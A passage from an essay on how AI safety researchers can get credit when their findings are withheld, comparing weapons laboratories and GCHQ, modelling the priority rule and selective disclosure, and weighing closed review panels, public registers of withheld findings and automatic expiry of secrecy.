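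Better studies are feasible. Companies could compare the promotions of researchers with similar performance ratings who had and hadn't been allowed to publish. Outsiders could send recruiters invented CVs that differed only in whether a safety project had led to a paper, a line in a model's credits or nothing public. Until somebody does such a study, whether internal recognition works as well as a publication in the AI job market is mostly a guess.

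### Where the weapons comparison breaks down

The weapons laboratories show that talented people will do secret work for decades, and that a closed community can give them real respect. But that respect was valuable largely because they rarely needed to leave.

Suppose a public record would be worth V in extra earnings when a researcher next changes jobs, and the chance of changing jobs in any year is p. Without the record, the researcher can expect to lose about pV a year. If V is $200,000 and only 3% of a laboratory's scientists leave each year, an extra $6,000 a year makes up for the loss.

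AI staff move more often. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 67% at OpenAI. This means about 11% and 18% leave each year, so the same record would be worth roughly $21,000 a year at Anthropic and $36,000 at OpenAI. These estimates leave out researchers who stay but use the threat of leaving to get a raise, and who also need outsiders to know how good they are.

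When testing stopped in 1992, younger weapons designers lost the main way their elders had proved themselves. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports Gusterson's view that morale at Los Alamos had by then fallen to its lowest in the laboratory's seven decades, which he blamed on policy decisions and poor management. Respect that exists only inside one institution can lose much of its value when the institution changes. An AI company could change as much in a year, for example by dissolving a safety team whose leaders were the only people who knew what its members had done.

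Secrecy also protected weapons designers from being scooped. Hardly anyone outside the weapons community could legally do the same research, let alone publish it, so a designer's standing inside it was fairly safe. At GCHQ, where the secret research was mathematics that any university could do, outsiders made the same discoveries and got most of the fame. AI safety research is closer to GCHQ's, because university groups can run many of the same experiments without a clearance.

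Finally, the laboratories all worked for one government. A Los Alamos physicist could present a secret result to people from Livermore, who competed for the same weapons contracts and could tell good work from bad. Frontier developers have no closed journal or conference for safety research. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some findings under an agreement, and the Forum could start a closed journal with named authors and reviewers from several companies. The four authors might then be able to cite a paper that a future employer could look up in its own copy of the journal, if that employer was a member.

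## Arguments over whether partial disclosure can replace open credit

A closed journal with reviewers from several companies would give safety researchers more recognition than an internal memo does. A defender of partial disclosure could go further and argue that they don't need open papers at all:

1. Scientific credit exists to reward the finder, certify the result and guide further work.
2. A small expert audience can do all three.
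3. Employers and funders can see what that audience concluded.
4. Nothing the company withheld would change the conclusion.

Therefore partial disclosure can replace open credit.

Each premise is true of some findings, but few findings satisfy all four.

### What credit pays for

The first premise leaves out the bargain that Dasgupta and David described, in which scientists receive credit in return for telling everyone what they found. Giving full credit for a finding that only ten people have read would break that bargain, as would giving full credit for a hash of a finding that has not been revealed. A defender could reply that the ten readers may have used the finding to fix three companies' models, which deserves some credit. That is fair, but it supports giving less credit for less disclosure, not full credit.

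The usual reason for giving all the credit to the first finder also weakens when the finding is secret. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) treats this rule as a way of spreading researchers across projects so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. A second success normally does add little, because nobody needs the same discovery twice. But if the first team keeps its finding secret, a later team that publishes provides nearly all the public benefit, as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did after GCHQ kept quiet. This is another reason for a sealed date to earn only a share of the credit.

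### A small audience of experts

Bright and Heesen (2023) would object to disclosing findings only to a small audience. In *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (the "communism" is Merton's norm of sharing), they propose that research is scientific to the extent that its authors open it to the scrutiny of the whole scientific community, which rules out a lot of commercial research. They say they chose this test to criticise such research, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks some of it is good. The test also doesn't show that people who do secret work deserve no credit. Seymour Sack, for example, won the Fermi Award for weapons designs that fail it completely.

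Who can read a finding also affects how likely a mistake is to be caught. Suppose each careful reader of an open paper has a 10% chance of noticing a certain error. Fifty such readers would have a 99% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^50), while three would have only a 27% chance. But reviewers inside a company can see data that a paper leaves out. If this raises each reviewer's chance to 40%, three of them would have a 78% chance of catching the error, compared with 65% for ten careful readers of an open paper. The calculation assumes that people miss things independently, but three reviewers who trained together and heard the same briefing from the company may all miss the same error.

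Many open papers probably get fewer than ten careful readers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. The test was also harsh, because a paper can't cite replications that appear after it, as they usually do. Still, open publication certifies very little if nobody checks the paper, and one good closed review could certify more.

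Closed review can also support an open paper. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, should normally require authors who claim that a frontier model is safe enough to publish their evidence. If publishing it would be too risky, a confidential panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence and publish a statement on its adequacy. The paper would then carry the label "Confidentially Reviewed". Authors who couldn't show the evidence even to the panel could mention the claim as background, but couldn't use it to argue that a model was fit for release.

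This would suit the four authors in the running example well, because they would have a public paper with their names on it and a panel would have seen the recipe. The panel would be hard to staff, because only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes could serve, and they would have to withdraw from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. Researchers at the British institute have written papers with Anthropic, so some of the best-qualified people might be ineligible. The pilot would also take at most five papers per conference.

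Disclosure to a small audience is least effective at guiding further work. A panel may learn that one training step caused the drop from 70 to 40, but a university group that hasn't seen the finding could still spend a year looking for the cause.

### Recognition that outsiders can't check

An employer can learn from a panel's praise of secret work only if the panel is selective. Suppose one finding in five is excellent. If a strict panel praises 90% of the excellent findings and 10% of the others, a finding it praises has a 69% chance of being excellent. If a generous panel praises the same share of excellent findings but 60% of the others, the chance falls to 27%, barely above the 20% the employer would have assumed without the panel. Anyone can judge how strict an open journal is by reading a few of its papers, but outsiders can't read the work a secret panel reviews, so they have to rely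 on what they know about the reviewers.

Outsiders sometimes recognize secret work, as Sack's award and Meta's recruitment drive show. But famous prizes go to a few people, often late in their careers, and a hiring manager can ask around about a well-known researcher more easily than about a recent graduate. Higher pay can make up for some of the lost credit, as Stern's comparison of job offers suggests, but it doesn't give the next employer any published work to judge.

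An approved public description of the finding, such as a prize citation or a sentence in an evaluator's report, would solve part of this problem, but some companies would object even to that. If a researcher can't describe the finding in any form, an employer has to take on trust both the importance of the work and the researcher's part in it.

### True findings and a misleading record

METR thought that most of Anthropic's redactions had little effect on its conclusions, which is decent evidence that withheld passages often don't matter. But METR was judging redactions to documents that Anthropic had decided to write. A company also chooses which findings to include in a document, and a company in METR's four-company pilot could have withdrawn from it without the public knowing.

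Suppose a company tests a training method meant to make an AI model's written reasoning more honest. Each test has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the method works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The company runs ten tests, gets four favourable results and six unfavourable ones, and publishes only the favourable ones.

A reader with no prior opinion would put the odds that the method works at 1 to 1. Each favourable result doubles those odds (0.8/0.4), so the four published results raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Each unfavourable result divides the odds by three (0.2/0.6), so a reader who saw all ten results would put them at 16 to 729, a probability of about 2%. The published results are all genuine, but a reader who takes them as the full record will be confident in a method that almost certainly doesn't work.

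In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner simulated this problem in a whole community. A propagandist shared the scientists' genuine results with policy makers, but only those that favoured one theory. In many scenarios, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong theory. Real regulators and employers are more suspicious than the simulated policy makers, since they know that companies choose what to publish. But without knowing how many results are missing, they can't tell how much to discount the ones they see.

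Selective disclosure also distorts credit between researchers. Suppose two equally good teams each make ten findings a year, one by building safeguards and the other by looking for failures. Eight of the safeguard team's findings make the company look good and two make it look bad, while the failure team has two good and eight bad. If the company releases 90% of the flattering findings and 30% of the unflattering ones, the safeguard team would average 7.8 public findings a year and the failure team only 4.2, which would give an ambitious researcher a good reason to avoid looking for failures.

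An outside reviewer can correct for much of this by choosing which tests to examine, but not if the reviewer gets only documents that the company selects. METR's employees at Anthropic may be able to make this correction, since they see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see.

### What the priority rule does to sharing

Open credit doesn't always encourage openness. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) argues that the priority rule gives competing teams a strong reason to withhold information, because the first team to reach the goal gets all the credit and sharing would help rivals reach it sooner. He uses mathematical models to argue that a general agreement to share could benefit everyone, so all scientists should be willing to sign it.

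Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, thinks that scientists often don't need such an agreement, because they can claim credit for each publishable step along the way. A simple case of his model shows why. Two equally fast teams are working on a project with two steps, each worth 16 points of credit. A team that finishes the first step can:

- **Publish it.** The team collects 16 points and then has an even chance of winning the other 16, so it expects 24 in total.
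- **Keep quiet and start on the second step.** If both steps take equally long on average, the team has a 50% chance of finishing the project before its rival finishes the first step, and would then collect all 32 points. Otherwise the rival publishes the first step, and the team is left with an even chance of the last 16. It expects 20 points in total.

Publishing is better here. But if the second step takes only a third as long as the first, the head start succeeds three times in four. Keeping quiet is then worth 26 points, so both teams do it. Heesen proves more generally that credit-seeking scientists will share every step as long as no later step earns more credit for the time it takes than an earlier one.

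The same numbers show how much credit a closed route would have to offer. Suppose the steps take equally long, and the team can tell its rival about the first step in a private briefing that earns a fraction s of the usual credit. The briefing is worth 16s + 8 points, while keeping quiet and publishing openly later is worth 20, so s must be at least 75% for the briefing to be worth as much. Existing arrangements between companies don't seem to give individual researchers close to that much credit unless an open paper follows.

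*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a forum post, applies both models to companies racing to build AI that matches people at most tasks. Its author doubts that Heesen's condition holds there, because whoever completes the last step would probably gain most of the value. But the author thinks an agreement limited to safety findings could work, since it shouldn't much change who wins, and each company presumably cares at least a little about safety. The author accepts that a company might break the agreement if a safety finding would also help a rival's product. The training recipe in the running example would help a rival in this way, as would much other current safety work.

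### Findings that open credit handles badly

In *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, Heesen (2018) argues that credit also encourages scientists to rush into print. In his model, a scientist works on a result until it has probability p of holding up. Reaching a higher p takes longer, and in one illustration the scientist completes studies at a rate of 1 − p².

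If journals accepted only correct results, the scientist would earn the most credit by maximising p(1 − p²), where p is the probability that the result is correct. That means stopping at p = 58%. If journals also accept 30% of wrong results, and these bring as much credit as correct ones, the scientist's best stopping point falls to 45%. But if each published error does as much harm as a correct result does good, the public would want the scientist to continue to 66%. The scientist can earn credit for a mistake while other people bear most of the harm. These acceptance rates and harms are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

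A closed route would ease some of the pressure on researchers to beat outside teams, but a safety team may feel more pressure from a new model's release date than from any rival. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Heesen mentions two studies in which drug companies could reproduce less than a quarter of the cancer-biology results they tested. That is a poor record for open science, but the companies could test those results only because other scientists had published them.

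The case for restricted disclosure is much stronger when the details are dangerous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He thinks researchers who learn something that could make AI significantly more capable should keep it closed. He would like a cross-organisation network whose members share such findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance AI's capabilities.

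Soares acknowledged that this would slow research down. In 2023, he guessed that the field was not yet close to such dangerous insights, and he thought closing it would hinder its growth. But he expected a successful field to come across serious improvements in capability before it made AI safe, so it would have to start working privately before those discoveries. He also thought it was much more important to stop people publishing research that directly aims to make AI more capable.

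It is hard to know when to make that change, and the priority rule rewards whoever worries least about it. Suppose five teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 20% chance of deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and the least cautious team gets the credit. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. Soares's network could reduce it by recognising the cautious teams' work, though only among its members.

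### Which findings and which researchers

The table compares the partial disclosure routes on the five things an open paper does. It describes how these routes usually work now, not how they might work after reform.

| Route | Fixes a date | Names the authors | Lets others check | Reaches people who can use it | Leaves a record for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Yes, with a hash or a neutral archive | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay, if the model is still available | Late | Late |
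| Redacted write-up | Yes | In research papers, but rarely in risk reports | Only what remains | Yes, without the removed parts | Yes, if it names them |
| Sanitized write-up | Only for what remains | Sometimes | Very little | A general message at best | Weak |
| External reviewer | In the reviewer's files | Rarely | The reviewer can | The public gets the judgement but little of the evidence | Rarely |
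| Government institute | In official files | Rarely | Officials can | Officials, and sometimes the public | Rarely |
| Cross-lab briefing | In the rival's files | Only if the presenters include them | The rival can | Companies that may have the same problem | None, unless a paper follows |

Without a closed route for disclosure, researchers would often stay silent about a hazardous finding. Readers can also sometimes judge the work without the dangerous details. Carlini and his colleagues lost very little by leaving one number out of their paper. Partial disclosure can therefore replace much of the open credit for a hazardous finding, provided that independent experts confirm both the result and the danger, and that the authors are publicly named. Otherwise, secrecy could keep a mistaken belief about the danger from being corrected, as in the botulinum case.

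When a finding is commercially sensitive, the company often withholds the part other developers most need. The company also benefits from the secrecy and usually decides how long it lasts. A redacted paper or a briefing can protect some of the authors' credit in the meantime, but is a poor permanent replacement for open publication. The team in the running example can get recognition for its warning now but eventually needs to publish the explanation.

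Closed routes work best for company staff. They have access to the evidence, somebody can vouch for them, and their pay makes up for some of the lost publicity. Even so, a senior colleague may give the briefing and be remembered for it, while the junior researcher who ran the experiment stays unknown. Hill and Stein's results suggest that the junior researcher also has more to lose if a rival publishes first.

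Academics can still publish what they discover themselves. An academic who finds a jailbreak can report it privately, wait for a fix and then write a paper, much as security researchers do. But academics can't build on or criticise research that companies keep closed, and they may unknowingly repeat it. Well-known academics might at least get a seat on a review panel.

Students and independent researchers usually can't impress the people who read the closed literature by responding to it, because they don't know what it contains. If the members of a closed network choose new members from people whose work they already know, they will mostly choose people like themselves. An unknown researcher can post an open paper without asking anyone in the network, but partial disclosure offers them nothing comparable.

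### Named authors on restricted reports

The simplest fix would be to put researchers' names on restricted reports and on the public judgements that rely on them. This is an inference from classified journals and the credits that companies publish for their models, not an established proposal for AI safety. Navaie wants the committee members who approve the secrecy to be publicly named, so that someone is accountable for it, but that wouldn't help the people who made the finding.

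A restricted report could list its authors as an ordinary paper does, with a sentence on what each person did. If some refused to be named for fear of retaliation, an evaluator could keep their names on file and release them if they changed their minds.

Companies might also resist naming authors because a public list of their best safety researchers would help rivals recruit them. The same list would help the researchers negotiate better pay. Naming authors doesn't prove that their work was good, so it would be most useful alongside a judgement from a strict, independent reviewer.

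Heesen also proposes giving credit, in science generally, for small publications and for sharing crucial details. For AI safety, this might mean treating a hint test sent to three rival companies as a contribution in its own right, even if the full paper comes a year later.

### A public register of withheld findings

Navaie proposes a public log of restrictions on safety research. For each restriction, a committee with outside members would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction or controlled access would help, how far to restrict it, and when to reconsider. The public entry would give the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed it. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half its members new, would review it.

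The procedure fits hazardous findings better than commercially sensitive ones. Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as a reason for withholding material, but the committee's questions are about misuse, and a company can't sensibly answer them if it is worried that a rival will build a better product. The log is also for research that somebody is trying to publish or rely on, so extending it to findings that a company would otherwise never mention is an inference from the proposal.

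A register would be useful even if it revealed nothing about the content of the withheld findings. In the example with ten tests, suppose readers know that the company withholds every unfavourable result and, for legitimate reasons, 20% of the favourable ones. They see four published results and six register entries for withheld ones. The chance of withholding any one result is 36% if the method works (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) and 68% if it doesn't (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). The odds that the method works are therefore 16 × (0.36/0.68)^6, or about 0.35 to 1, a probability of 26%. That is still well above the 2% that the full evidence supports, but much closer to it than the 94% that readers would get from the four published results alone.

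The company could defeat the register by leaving out its most embarrassing findings. Since 2005, leading medical journals have partly addressed a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, so that no one can hide a trial after seeing its results. An AI company runs far too many small experiments to register them all, but it could register the tests it plans to use in a risk report before running them.

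For the finding about written reasoning, the entry could give the date, the authors' names, the general subject and "trade secret" as the reason for withholding the recipe. This might tell rivals where to look, as an advance notice of a delayed paper might. To reduce that risk, the company could delay the public entry for a few months if an outside body held a dated copy.

### Automatic expiry of secrecy

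A register with no deadlines could become a list of findings that nobody ever releases. Navaie's scheme gives each restriction a review date and allows time-locked release once the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists. But the committee can renew a restriction at its review, so the review date is not an automatic expiry date.

The idea that secrecy about AI safety findings should expire by default is an inference from government secrecy rules and Project Zero's deadlines. Under a 2009 American executive order, most historically valuable secret records become public after 25 years unless an agency gets an exemption. The rule does not cover secret nuclear weapons designs. AI companies would need much shorter periods, but the same distinction makes sense. They could end commercial secrecy after perhaps two years and keep findings about a serious hazard secret for as long as independent experts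 agreed that the hazard remained.

Disclosing the training recipe after two years would often hurt the company less than it fears, because a rival may well have worked it out by then. A company that wanted more time could ask an outside panel for an extension, but it shouldn't be able to grant itself one by calling a trade secret a hazard.

Expiry could also lead a company to skip an experiment, or to tell its staff not to write anything down, because it would have to publish any awkward finding two years later. To counter this, outside evaluators would have to choose some of the tests, and the law might need to give some protection to companies that promptly investigate and fix problems.

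As with a sealed hash, the authors would need the company's promise in writing in case they leave before the secrecy expires.
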